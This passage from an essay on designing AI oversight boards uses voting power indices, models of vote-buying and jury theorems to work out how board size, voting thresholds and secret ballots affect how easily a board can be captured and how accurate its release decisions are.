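Petróczy then found that each country's power comes closest to its share of the votes when the threshold is 58% or 59%. At 58%, the United States has 16.93% of the power, and no country's power differs from its share of the votes by more than about 3% of that share. However, raising the threshold from a simple majority to 58% lowers the power to act from about 0.5 to 0.26. The gap between power and votes also exists on a board that gives its chair an extra vote and in a company with several classes of shares, but not on a board with equal votes.

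### Doing the calculation

An analyst can check every possible coalition on a small board. Seven members can form 128 coalitions, few enough to list on a sheet of paper. The largest ethics board that Schuett and colleagues compared had 22 seats, which gives about 4.2 million coalitions. An ordinary computer can check them all in seconds.

A polynomial makes the count shorter. For each of the other members, write a factor (1 + x^w), where w is that member's number of votes, and multiply the factors together. The coefficient of each power of x is then the number of coalitions with that many votes. For a board of seven with one vote each, the six other members give

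(1 + x)^6 = 1 + 6x + 15x² + 20x³ + 15x⁴ + 6x⁵ + x⁶.

With a threshold of five, a member with one vote is pivotal when the others provide exactly four votes, so the number of coalitions in which that member is pivotal is the coefficient of x⁴, which is 15. For a member with w votes and a threshold of q, the analyst adds up the coefficients of x^(q − w) through x^(q − 1). The Shapley–Shubik index needs a second variable to track the size of each coalition.

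The IMF's 191 members can form about 3 × 10^57 coalitions, too many to list, so Petróczy used a program that stores the game as a decision diagram. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) speeds up the polynomial method with the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique for multiplying long polynomials. Both indices are NP-hard to compute in general, but this doesn't matter in practice for a board of seven.

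Differing definitions are a more likely source of error. Kakimura and Terai divide the Banzhaf count by 2^n instead of the usual 2^(n − 1), which halves the result. Penrose's original measure was also half of Banzhaf's. Figures from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same denominator.

### Influence over outcomes, or a share of a prize

*Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) argues that the two best-known indices measure different kinds of power. One kind is a member's influence over whether a motion passes. In this case, members vote on the merits, the result affects everyone however they voted, and the ballot could be secret. Felsenthal and Machover argue that serious attempts to measure this kind of power all lead to the Banzhaf measure or a variant of it, including Coleman's measures.

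The other question, which the Shapley–Shubik index addresses, is what share a member can expect of a prize that the winners divide among themselves. Dividing the prize involves bargaining and binding promises, so members must be able to see how the others voted. The index assumes that members join a coalition in random order. Felsenthal and Machover don't consider this realistic, and they point out that Shapley and Shubik themselves called it only a convenient device. In their view, the index must rest on general principles for dividing a prize fairly, and no index of this kind has won full agreement.

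In a vote on releasing a model, a member's power is their influence over the outcome. The release has the same consequences for the public whether a particular member supported or opposed it, and the winning side has nothing to divide. The Banzhaf and Coleman measures are therefore the right tools for most decisions of an oversight board. The Shapley–Shubik index becomes relevant if the winners share something, such as committee posts or money from an outsider who pays whoever delivers a decision.

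For many voting bodies, the choice between the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices makes little difference. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, calculated both for the EU's Council of Ministers and reported that the two rarely rank countries differently. The indices can differ greatly, however, when one large voter faces many small ones. Petróczy gives the example of a voter with 20% of the votes and 300 others who share the rest equally, with a threshold of 50%. The large voter's normalised Banzhaf index is 99.89%, but its Shapley–Shubik index is 24.92%. The Banzhaf index treats each vote as a coin flip, so the small voters' yes votes nearly always come to about 40% of the total, which leaves the large voter to decide. The Shapley–Shubik index assumes that voters join in a random order, in which the large voter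 is pivotal only about a quarter of the time.

Some evidence suggests that the Banzhaf index is closer to reality in such cases. Leech compared the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices for shareholders in British companies, where specialists believe that a few large holders have far more control than their share of the votes. De Raaij and colleagues report that only the Banzhaf index matched this view.

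### How well coin flips describe real votes

*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* emphasises that every index rests on a statistical model of voting, usually one in which each person votes by flipping a coin. Under the coin-flip model, the chance that one vote decides an election with n voters is proportional to 1/√n. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this prediction on elections in the United States and Europe and rejected it. They found that the chance was roughly proportional to 1/n. A vote in an electorate 100 times larger is therefore about 100 times less likely to be decisive, while the coin-flip model predicts that it is only 10 times less likely.

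The model fails because real vote shares don't settle closer to 50% as the electorate grows. The Shapley–Shubik index doesn't fit the same data either. It treats every coalition size as equally likely, but Gelman and colleagues found that near-even splits were more common than lopsided ones.

These results come from mass elections, and oversight boards vary too little in size for the difference between 1/n and 1/√n to matter. But the assumption that members vote independently is just as doubtful on a board. Members read the same evidence, talk to each other and hear the same presentation from the developer. If the other six members of a board always agree, the seventh is never pivotal at a threshold of four, five or six, regardless of the Banzhaf measure in the table above.

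The assumption that yes and no are equally likely causes another problem at high thresholds. De Raaij and colleagues tried to set the votes of the 21 supervisors in Ontario County, New York, so that each one's share of Banzhaf power matched the share of the population they represented. At a threshold of three quarters, the town of Victor, with 14.1% of the population, needed 26.5% of the votes to get a matching share of power. That would give Victor a veto, because any member with more than 25% of the votes can block every motion at that threshold. The same method gave the largest member an undeserved veto in seven of the 16 New York counties they studied. They propose instead assuming that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the threshold, which makes close votes common again.

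Members of an oversight board could be much more likely to vote yes than no, for example if the developer submits only the releases it expects the board to approve. Suppose each of the other six members independently has a 0.9 probability of voting yes. A member's probability of being pivotal is then 0.015 at a threshold of four, 0.098 at five, 0.354 at six and 0.531 at seven. These probabilities rise steeply with the threshold, whereas the coin-flip figures fall. A designer who expects most motions to pass should therefore calculate the measure using a realistic rate of yes votes as well as coin flips.

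### Judging a charter before its members are known

Garrett and Tsebelis raised a more basic objection during a long dispute over the European Union. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), they argued that power indices either ignore voters' preferences or include them in ways that give unstable results. They also argued that indices can't capture the strategic effects of procedure, especially the power to set the agenda.

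In the contest over Anthropic's designated director, for example, the trust moves first by choosing a nominee. If it expects the committee to refuse one candidate, it can name another whom the committee will tolerate. The Banzhaf measure would still be 0.75 if the committee made the nomination and the trust had to respond.

Felsenthal and Machover reply that indices ignore preferences on purpose. A constitution lasts longer than the people who first serve under it, and their opinions and alliances change. Its designers should therefore judge the rules without knowing who will hold which seat, behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Analysts can account for preferences later, as an addition to the power that the rules alone provide. They can also represent procedure by combining simple games into complex ones, as in the two-tier calculation for Anthropic's trust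 and board.

Felsenthal and Machover also examined an alternative measure that other researchers had designed to meet the objection about preferences. It gives every voter an ideal outcome, and a voter has more power if results tend to land closer to that ideal than they would for someone with no influence. Felsenthal and Machover proved that this measure equals the Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant if nothing is known about the ideals, the proposals or the status quo, so that all are assumed to be spread evenly and independently over a symmetrical range. Each voter is then equally likely to prefer the proposal or the status quo, which matches the coin-flip assumption behind the Banzhaf measure.

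Other researchers had defended power indices as a tool for designing institutions under uncertainty. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices in the European Union* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis criticised this defence for modelling uncertainty as an even spread of outcomes across all possible states of the world.

For most seats on an oversight board, Felsenthal and Machover have the better argument, because nobody writing a charter today can know how a trustee appointed in ten years will see the risks of a particular model. Their argument is weaker for a seat that the developer fills, because the developer's interest in releasing its products is likely to last as long as the charter. A designer can calculate a baseline by treating every vote as a coin flip, then repeat the calculation with the votes of the developer's appointees fixed. On a board of seven that needs four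 votes to approve a release, the chance of approval is 0.50 at baseline. It rises to 0.81 if two developer appointees always vote yes and the other five members flip coins.

There is little laboratory evidence on whether measured voting power predicts what people obtain. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which subjects received blocks of votes and interacted in supervised online chat rooms. The researchers chose the setting and subjects to remove outside political influences, leaving logrolling, the trading of votes, as the main force. Two standard power indices reflected the subjects' voting power, while other indices and the share of votes did not. Trading votes is closer to bargaining over a prize than to judging whether a model is safe. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a member's vote would be worth to a buyer than of who decides a release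 when members vote on the merits.

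## How many votes an outsider must win, and at what price

The voting rule determines how many members an outsider must win over to control a board, and it affects the price of each vote. Figures without a named source are new calculations and assume that every member attends and has one vote. Prices are in money for simplicity, but an outsider could instead offer a job or a research grant.

### Passing and blocking add up to n + 1

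As with halts, the q members needed to carry any motion and the n − q + 1 needed to block it add up to n + 1. On a board of seven the sum is eight, so whatever the threshold, an outsider needs to win over at most four members either to carry a motion or to block one.

A designer who expects pressure mainly from the developer can set different thresholds for different motions. Suppose a board of seven approves new releases and can also halt running systems. If both motions need five votes, the developer must win over five members to get an approval but only three to defeat a halt. If an approval needs five votes and a halt needs three, the developer must win over five members in either case. But any three members can then halt every system as well as refuse every release, so a competitor who wanted to obstruct the developer would need to win over only three.

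Each extra seat adds one to the sum of the votes needed to carry a motion and the votes needed to block one. Under a simple majority, an outsider needs three members on a board of five, four on a board of seven and five on a board of nine, whether it wants to carry a motion or block one.

### Influence before a majority

An outsider has a lot of influence before it controls a majority. Suppose two members of a board of five always vote as the outsider wishes, and the other three each flip a coin. The outsider loses only if all three vote against it, which happens one time in eight, so it gets its way 87.5% of the time. If all five members flipped coins, it would get its way 50% of the time.

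A bloc of b members passes a motion if at least q − b of the other n − b members vote yes. Under a simple majority, a bloc of two gets its way 81% of the time on a board of seven and 77% on a board of nine. A bloc of three on a board of seven gets its way 94% of the time.

On the board of seven, the first ally raises the outsider's success rate by about 16 percentage points, the second by another 16, and the third by 12.5. The fourth ally, who completes the majority, adds only six. A safeguard triggered only when an outsider controls most of the seats would therefore come too late to prevent most of the outsider's influence.

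Raising the threshold makes the bloc's power depend on whether it wants a motion to pass or fail. If the board of seven needs five votes to pass a motion, two allies who want it to pass succeed 50% of the time, compared with 23% if all seven members flip coins. Two allies who want it to fail succeed 97% of the time.

### When the other members think alike

Members who read the same evidence won't vote independently, which can make a bloc much weaker or much stronger. The table shows how often a bloc gets its way in a simple-majority vote under four assumptions about the other members.

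| Board and bloc | Others flip separate coins | Others share a leaning | Others always agree | Others split as evenly as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 87.5% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Two of seven | 81% | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Two of nine | 77% | 62.5% | 50% | 100% |
| Three of seven | 94% | 80% | 50% | 100% |

In the "share a leaning" column, all the uncaptured members have the same probability of voting yes, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This roughly represents evidence that is sometimes clear and sometimes mixed. When the evidence is clear, most uncaptured members vote the same way and the bloc can't change the result.

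If the uncaptured members always agree, they outvote the bloc whenever they disagree with it, so it has no influence. If they belong to two hostile camps of nearly equal size, the bloc decides every vote. A board that balances safety advocates against industry supporters could therefore be easier to capture than one whose members share a professional standard, because two captured members could settle every dispute between the camps. Agreement among the uncaptured members protects the board only if the developer isn't the source of their shared view.

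### Paying only for the decisive vote

An outsider with too few allies may try to buy votes. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that bribing a majority can cost almost nothing if the outsider can pay more for decisive votes than for others, although one would expect it to cost more than bribing one person.

On the hypothetical board of Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ewa, three yes votes approve a release. All five members oppose the release of a dangerous model, and each would give up $100,000 to prevent it. The developer promises each of them $1 for a yes vote, plus $100,000 if that vote is pivotal. The outcomes open to Ana depend on how the others vote.

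| Yes votes from the other four | If Ana votes no | If Ana votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | Model withheld; she gets nothing | Model withheld; she gets $1 |
| Two | Model withheld; she gets nothing | Model released; she suffers $100,000 of harm and gets $100,001 |
| Three or four | Model released; she suffers $100,000 of harm | Model released; she suffers $100,000 of harm and gets $1 |

Ana is $1 better off voting yes in every row. The other members face the same choice, so all five vote yes and nobody is pivotal. The developer pays $5 for a release that does the members $500,000 of harm. If Ana alone decided, the developer would have had to pay her $100,000.

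The members can't avoid this by talking to each other, since each would still gain $1 by breaking a promise to vote no. They would need agreements they could enforce, such as fines for anyone who votes yes. In an earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó (2004) shows that the trick works on a board of any size and at any threshold short of unanimity. If the vote must be unanimous, all five yes votes are pivotal and the developer owes $500,005.

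Requiring unanimity protects the board only when the developer needs yes votes. If a halt must be unanimous, the developer can block it by buying one member. Letting any one member order a halt prevents this, because the developer would then have to buy all five.

The $5 price rests on assumptions that favour the buyer. The developer must see how each member voted, and the members must believe its promises and care only about the result. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, point out that the developer also needs enough money to back its promises. If exactly three members voted yes, it would owe $300,003. Dal Bó finds that a buyer who can offer only a fixed sum for a yes vote must fully compensate a majority, which costs $300,000 here.

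Dal Bó also considers a charter that lets members switch to a unanimity rule by secret vote after hearing the offers. This prevents the nearly free capture. On the board of five, the price rises to $500,000 if any one member can make the switch, but only to $100,000 if all five must agree to it. Letting one member make the switch in effect gives every member a veto, which Dal Bó thinks would make a real committee quite ineffective.

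### Buying more votes than necessary

Fixed payments can still be cheap if members are unsure how their colleagues will vote. Louis-Sidois and Musolff study a buyer who knows only the range of harm a proposal might do to each member. In their main example, each member's harm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that member knows the figure. The buyer wants the proposal to be certain to pass, even if the members settle on the voting pattern worst for the buyer.

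On a board of three with a threshold of two, paying all three members costs the buyer less than paying only two. Two members would each need a payment of 1, the largest possible harm, for a total of 2. If the buyer offers to pay all three, a member whose harm is v accepts any payment greater than v times the chance that his vote is pivotal. If the other two accept whenever their own harm is below v, that chance is 2v(1 − v). The member's expected harm from voting yes is then 2v²(1 − v), which is never more than 8/27. A payment slightly above 8/27 to each member therefore wins over all three, for a total of about 0.89.

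A single decision-maker would cost 1 to buy, so the board of three is cheaper. The table applies the paper's formulas to larger boards and gives prices as multiples of the largest harm one member could suffer.

| Members | Threshold | Price if all vote at once | Price if they vote in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Three | 1.04 | 1.67 |
| Seven | Four | 1.18 | 1.75 |
| Seven | Five | 1.59 | 2.33 |
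| Seven | Six | 2.38 | 3.50 |
| Seven | Seven | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Nine | Five | 1.30 | 1.80 |

Moving from requiring all but one vote to requiring unanimity raises the price of capture far more than any other one-vote increase, because every vote becomes pivotal. On boards this small, having members vote in turn also makes capture more expensive. Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that it makes capture cheaper on large committees, where early voters can accept the money and count on later ones to reject the proposal.

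The buyer gains from making each member think their own vote matters little. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an earlier version of this model, applies the idea to the jury-tampering case against the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa. Testimony suggested that Hoffa had tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury.

### A rival who can buy the votes back

An outsider may also face a rival who can pay for votes. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) model a buyer who makes offers first and a rival who then gets a last chance to break up the coalition. They find that buying more members than a motion needs is often cheaper than buying the bare minimum.

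Suppose seven members don't care about the result and vote for whoever pays more. The motion needs four votes to pass. A buyer wants it to pass, and a rival will spend up to W to defeat it. If the buyer pays four members, the rival needs to win back only one, so the buyer must offer each W, for a total of 4W. If the buyer pays five, the rival must win back two, so W/2 each is enough and the total falls to 2.5W. With six members, each payment is W/3 and the total is 2W. With all seven, the rival must win back four, so each payment is W/4 and the total is 1.75W.

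The cheapest price of carrying a motion on such a board is therefore

n / (n − q + 1) × W.

The denominator is the number of members the rival needs for a blocking coalition. An outsider who wants to stop a motion faces a rival who needs q votes to carry it, so the price of blocking is n/q × W. These are the prices for a board of seven:

| Threshold | Members needed to carry a motion | Price of carrying it | Members needed to block it | Price of blocking it |
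|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Four | 1.75W | Four | 1.75W |
| Five | Five | 2.33W | Three | 1.40W |
| Six | Six | 3.50W | Two | 1.17W |
| Seven | Seven | 7.00W | One | 1.00W |

Adding seats raises the price of buying a board much less than raising the voting threshold does. Under a simple majority, going from five seats to nine raises the price only from 1.67W to 1.8W, and even a board of 999 would cost slightly less than 2W. Raising the threshold from four votes to five on a seven-seat board brings the price to 2.33W. Under these assumptions, the price of buying the board is a weak reason to enlarge it, though there may be other reasons, such as the accuracy of its decisions.

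Members who oppose the motion change the buyer's best plan, because the buyer must compensate each extra member for an unwelcome vote. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, work out examples with seven members and a rival who will spend 12. If the members are almost indifferent, the buyer should pay all seven, for a total of 25. If each needs nearly 20 just to overcome their own opposition, the buyer should pay only four, but the total rises to 128, so members' firm views protected this board far better than the rival's money did.

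Banks (2000) showed in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* that one of the theory's original conditions for a bare majority to be cheapest was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the error but argued that the new results supported their general claim that bare majorities should be rare. The arithmetic for seven indifferent members doesn't depend on the faulty condition.

### The price of one vote

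There may be no rival willing to pay to keep an AI model off the market. The public has an interest in safety but no fund for paying board members. If W is zero and the members are indifferent, the formula above gives a price of zero, so the price must depend on the least that members will accept.

Peyton Young's *Power, Prices, and Incomes in Voting Systems* (1977) treats the price of a member's vote as a measure of power. The indices of Banzhaf and of Shapley and Shubik count the cases in which a member can change the result, but Young objected that a member also needs a reason to change it. In his model, members announce their prices and a lobbyist buys the cheapest winning coalition. Unless some member has a veto, competition drives the prices to zero, because anyone the lobbyist leaves out can offer to vote for less. Young considered this unrealistic because taking a bribe involves risk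 and trouble, so he gave each member a minimum price.

On a board with equal votes and equal minimum prices, no member can charge more than the minimum as long as the threshold is short of unanimity. If the minimum is $50,000, raising the threshold on a board of seven from four votes to five raises the price of carrying a motion from $200,000 to $250,000 and lowers the price of blocking one from $200,000 to $150,000. The two prices always add up to n + 1 times the minimum, which is the identity from the start of the section expressed in money. Unlike a higher threshold, strict conflict-of-interest rules and good pay would raise both prices at once, by making members less willing to risk their seats.

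No one can undercut a member who has a veto. Young (1978) shows that stable prices exist whenever nobody has a veto. In the contest over Anthropic's designated director, the trust's agreement is essential, while the nominating committee and the employees can replace each other. A buyer could get the committee and the employees to underbid each other, but would have to meet whatever price the trust named. The Banzhaf measure gives the trust three times the power of either the committee or the employees, which understates its bargaining advantage.

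Young's historical example is the Treaty of Union of 1707, which joined Scotland and England. In 1714 George Lockhart, a Scottish opponent of the union, published a list of 32 members of the Scottish Parliament whom he accused of taking bribes to support it. The alleged bribes ranged from about £11 to £12,325 for the Duke of Queensberry. All but one of the 32 voted for the union. Whether or not Lockhart's figures were right, the exception illustrates a practical problem for buyers, who can't go to court if a member takes the money and votes the other way.

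### Whether a larger board is harder to buy

A larger board costs more to buy when the outsider has no rival. At a fixed minimum price per member, going from five seats to nine under a simple majority raises the cost by two thirds, from three payments to five. In Groseclose and Snyder's model, which includes a rival, the same change raises the cost by only 8%. Morgan and Várdy (2011) go further in *On the buyability of voting bodies*, finding that a larger body is harder to buy when there is one interest group but may be easier to buy than a smaller one when groups compete.

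A member of a large board also has less reason to refuse a bribe. Felgenhauer and Grüner (2008), in *Committees and Special Interests*, study members who each hold some information about the right decision and face pressure from interest groups. If the vote is open, a member earns the reward for an insincere vote even when it changes nothing, but the vote does harm only when it is pivotal. As the board grows, each vote is less likely to be pivotal, so a smaller reward can outweigh the expected harm.

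If a member expects each of the others to vote independently and with equal odds of yes or no, her chance of being pivotal under a simple majority is 37.5% on a board of five, 31% on a board of seven and 27% on a board of nine. If a bad release would do her $100,000 of harm, the expected harm from selling her vote is $37,500 on the board of five and about $27,300 on the board of nine. Buying a bare majority at those prices costs $112,500 on the board of five and about $137,000 on the board of nine, so making the board 80% larger raises the total price by only about 22%.

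Felgenhauer and Grüner find cases where adding members improves decisions only if sessions are closed. They also find that opposing interest groups don't cancel each other out, so inviting a safety campaign to lobby the board as hard as the developer does wouldn't restore a neutral decision.

The advice changes again if the outsider persuades instead of paying. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) models a committee that learns from its own members, who must work to obtain information, and from a lobbyist who wants a policy to pass. Letting the most demanding member decide alone beats every other voting rule. It makes good policies more likely to pass and bad ones less likely, and each member does less work to find information. But an outsider would then have to bribe only that member. A board that relies heavily on evidence from the developer and has strong protections against payments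 could give its strictest member more power. Where payments are the larger risk, requiring an outsider to win over several people is safer.

### Secret ballots

With a secret ballot, the developer can't pay Ana for a pivotal vote because it never learns how she voted. It can only promise to pay her if the AI model is released. In Dal Bó's model, the price for the board of five then rises from $5 to $300,000, because three members must each receive enough to accept the harm.

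But secrecy adds nothing against a lone buyer who can offer only a fixed sum for each yes vote. In Dal Bó's model, that buyer also has to pay $300,000, whether the ballot is open or secret. This fits Morgan and Várdy's finding that a secret ballot is effective when interest groups compete, but much less so when there is only one. They compare payments for votes with payments for outcomes, while the large gain on the board of five comes from ruling out promises tied to pivotal votes. The gain from secrecy therefore depends on how elaborate a deal an outsider could make and enforce.

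A secret ballot also keeps the people the members are supposed to serve from seeing who betrayed them. Suppose a board has three members and a threshold of two. A release would do each member $100,000 of harm, and being blamed for it would cost each another $50,000 in lost reputation. If votes are public, only those who vote yes are blamed. The developer can promise $100,000 for a pivotal vote, which it never has to pay, and compensate all three members for their lost reputations, a total of $150,000. If votes are secret, the public blames every member for a bad release, and the developer must pay two members $150,000 each, a total of $300,000.

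In this example, secrecy doubles the price. This advantage disappears once the personal cost of blame reaches $200,000, twice the harm from the release itself. Public votes then also let the public identify and replace the members who took bribes and keep the honest ones. Dal Bó therefore recommends secrecy unless members face strong pressure from people who can judge their votes well.

Whether an AI oversight board should vote openly depends heavily on who can put pressure on its members. If the developer decides on reappointment, open votes let it punish members who refuse a release. If an independent body decides and has the expertise to judge the board's reasons, the case for open votes is stronger. A charter could also show that body the votes in confidence and hide them from the developer, though a leak would let the outsider learn how members voted while the public still could not.

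Hiding members' names may not be enough if the board publishes the vote count. A count of 5–0 reveals every vote, and even a closer count is useful to a buyer. Vardy and Morgan found in a 2007 working paper that voting bodies are uniquely vulnerable when interest groups can base payments on both individual votes and vote shares. Dal Bó also mentions schemes that use the share of yes votes to buy the outcome of a secret ballot for negligible sums, but they are complicated and work less reliably. A small board that adopts secret ballots should announce only whether a motion passed.

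### What buyers and sellers did in experiments

Fehrler and Schneider tested Groseclose and Snyder's model in Zurich with 162 students. Pairs of students played rival lobbies bidding for the votes of seven computerised legislators. Each legislator voted for the better offer after taking its own preference into account. In some sessions one lobby bid first, and in others both bid at once.

The students did buy more votes than a majority needed, and most of the predicted differences between scenarios appeared. For example, the first lobby bribed fewer legislators when they were more strongly opposed to a motion. The theory was less successful at predicting the exact number of bribes. In all five scenarios with identical legislators, the average number differed significantly from the prediction, although the most common number matched it in four. The exception was the scenario in which winning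 was most expensive but still profitable, where about a third of the first lobbies offered nothing. The theory was also less accurate when both lobbies bid at once, which may be closer to real lobbying.

These results support the claim that buyers pay for a safety margin. They don't show whether a human board member would accept an offer, because the computerised legislators always took the better deal.

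*Bribery* (Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen, 2016) reports an experiment in which two participants competed for a prize and could each offer a bribe to the referee who chose the winner. Bribes distorted the decision when the referee could keep only the winner's bribe, but had no effect when the referee kept both regardless of who won. An experiment in an Indian market confirmed the pattern. The researchers concluded that greed, rather than a wish to return a favour, explained the referees' choices.

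A referee who decides alone and briefly differs greatly from a trustee who deals with the same company for years, and gratitude may matter more in a long relationship. Still, the experiment suggests that a charter should first address benefits that depend on the decision. Shares that gain value when a model is released, or a job that goes only to members who approved it, resemble the bribes that changed the referees' decisions, while a fixed fee that the developer owes a member however she votes resembles the harmless ones.

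## Choosing the approval threshold

Even when no outsider has won over any members, a board will sometimes approve an unsafe system or refuse a safe one. Raising the number of yes votes needed for approval makes wrongful approvals rarer and wrongful refusals more common. It also makes approvals more expensive to buy and easier to block. The best threshold depends on how well the members judge, how much worse one mistake is than the other, and how likely an outsider is to control some of the votes.

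Percentages without a named source are new calculations for a full board, and they assume that a model stays off the market until the board approves it.

### How accurate a majority is

The Marquis de Condorcet published the first theorem about the accuracy of votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists its premises: the board chooses between two options by majority vote, and its members are competent and independent. Competence means that each member has the same probability p, above one half, of being right. Independence means that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these premises, a majority of an odd-sized board is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the board grows.

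Suppose seven members each judge correctly 70% of the time. A simple majority of them is right 87.4% of the time. Higher thresholds give these error rates:

| Yes votes needed | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Five | 2.9% | 35.3% |
| Six | 0.4% | 67.1% |
| Seven | 0.02% | 91.8% |

Wrongful refusals rise so steeply because a safe system gets only 4.9 yes votes on average, which is already slightly below a threshold of five.

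Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but better evidence can reduce both. If each member had enough evidence to be right 80% of the time, a threshold of five votes would approve 0.5% of unsafe systems and refuse 14.8% of safe ones.

### Matching the threshold to the cost of each mistake

*The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule for a committee of fixed size. The rule depends on how skilled the members are, how common good and bad proposals are, and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If all members are equally skilled, the rule reduces to a threshold, which a designer can find in three steps.

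The designer first measures how strongly a given vote points to safety. If k of n members vote yes, that result is

(p / (1 − p))^(2k − n)

times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, uses the same expression for the votes of judges in a criminal court. Each no cancels one yes, and every yes left over multiplies the odds of safety by p / (1 − p), which is 2.33 for members who are right 70% of the time. A 5–2 vote leaves three, so it multiplies the odds by 2.33³, or 12.7.

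The burden of proof, R, is the loss from approving an unsafe system times the chance that a submitted system is unsafe, divided by the loss from refusing a safe system times the chance that a submitted system is safe. The best threshold is the smallest number of yes votes whose strength is at least R.

| Best threshold on a board of seven | Strength of that many yes votes | Range of R |
|---|---|---|
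| Four | 2.33 | 0.43 to 2.33 |
| Five | 12.7 | 2.33 to 12.7 |
| Six | 69.2 | 12.7 to 69.2 |
| Seven | 377 | 69.2 to 377 |

If half of the submitted systems are unsafe, R is the ratio of the harm from a wrongful approval to the harm from a wrongful refusal. A designer who considers a wrongful approval ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal should require five votes in this case. If one system in ten is unsafe, five votes are better than four only if a wrongful approval is at least 21 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A developer that carefully screens its models before submitting them therefore weakens the case for a high threshold.

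For catastrophic risks, the formula can imply that no approval threshold is high enough. If one system in ten is unsafe and a wrongful approval is more than about 3,400 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, even a unanimous vote of these seven members isn't strong enough evidence to justify approval. The remedy would be better tests.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's rule also covers members who are better at recognising one kind of system than the other. Suppose each member recognises 90% of safe systems but only 50% of unsafe ones, as might happen if most of their information came from the developer. If half of the systems are unsafe, members are still right 70% of the time on average. But the best threshold is now six, even if both mistakes are equally bad. With a threshold of four, the board would approve half of all unsafe systems. With a threshold of six, it would approve 6.3% of them and refuse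 15.0% of safe ones.

If some members are much better judges than others, giving their votes more weight makes the board's decisions more accurate. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* shows when a group should use a simple majority, a weighted vote or the judgment of one expert. If one member is right 95% of the time and six others are right 60% of the time, the expert should decide alone, because her vote is stronger evidence than the other six combined, even when they all disagree with her. This makes the board more accurate, but letting any one member decide also makes it easier to capture.

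### Allowing for captured seats

A designer can include capture in the same calculation. If two of the seven members are captured and always vote yes, a threshold of five requires only three yes votes from the other five members. The board then approves 16.3% of unsafe systems instead of 2.9%. With a threshold of four it approves 47.2%, and with six it approves 3.1%, so the charter must require six votes to keep wrongful approvals near 3%.

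However, a board of seven honest members refuses 67.1% of safe systems at a threshold of six. Two members who always vote no can also block every release at that threshold, compared with 83% of safe releases at a threshold of five. A threshold of six makes sense only if the developer is far more likely than its rivals to get allies onto the board.

### What larger boards add

The jury theorem is a better argument for a larger board than the price of bribes is. The table compares a simple majority with a threshold one vote higher, again with members who are right 70% of the time.

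| Board size | Either error under a simple majority | Threshold one vote higher | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 16.3% | Four | 3.1% | 47.2% |
| Seven | 12.6% | Five | 2.9% | 35.3% |
| Nine | 9.9% | Six | 2.5% | 27.0% |
| Eleven | 7.8% | Seven | 2.2% | 21.0% |

Increasing the board from seven to 11 members cuts wrongful refusals by two fifths at the higher threshold and slightly reduces wrongful approvals. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan point out in *Is diversity in capabilities desirable when adding decision makers?* that even a slight gain in accuracy justifies adding decision-makers if a correct decision is valuable enough.

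But the gain depends on independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) describe as "notoriously violated" in practice. They replace the premise with a more defensible one and prove a weaker theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. Their handbook chapter, *Jury Theorems*, also finds a tension between independence and competence. For example, if board members all read the same misleading safety report, they may make independent errors in interpreting it, but each of them is probably wrong on that case.

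Suppose the members of a seven-person board all read the evidence the same way in half of cases, and this shared reading is right 70% of the time. In the other half they judge independently, each with the same 70% accuracy. A simple majority is then right 78.7% of the time, and adding members can never raise that above 85%. Raising the threshold doesn't help much. The board approves 21.3% of unsafe systems if approval requires four votes, 16.4% if it requires five and 15.0% if it requires all seven, because a shared mistake produces seven yes votes. A second source of evidence, such as an outside laboratory that tests the model, would do more for this board than extra seats or a higher threshold.

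Members of a larger board also have less reason to prepare. A member who guesses is right half the time, and preparation raises this to 70%. On a board of seven with a simple majority, her vote matters only when the other six split evenly, so her preparation raises the board's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. On a board of 11, it adds only 2.1. If the members of the larger board prepared less and their individual accuracy fell from 70% to 65%, the board would be right 85.1% of the time, less often than a board of seven whose members were still 70% accurate.

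Impatience can do similar damage. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that can decide now or collect more information. Impatient members do more harm under simple majority than under a supermajority rule, because they can end the discussion sooner. In this model, a higher threshold leads to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. The error table for seven members doesn't include this benefit, because it treats accuracy as fixed.

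### Why unanimity can backfire

All of these calculations assume that members vote as their own evidence suggests. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that under a unanimity rule, members who want the right result may have a reason to vote against their own evidence. Its model of juries that must be unanimous to convict also applies to a board that must be unanimous to approve.

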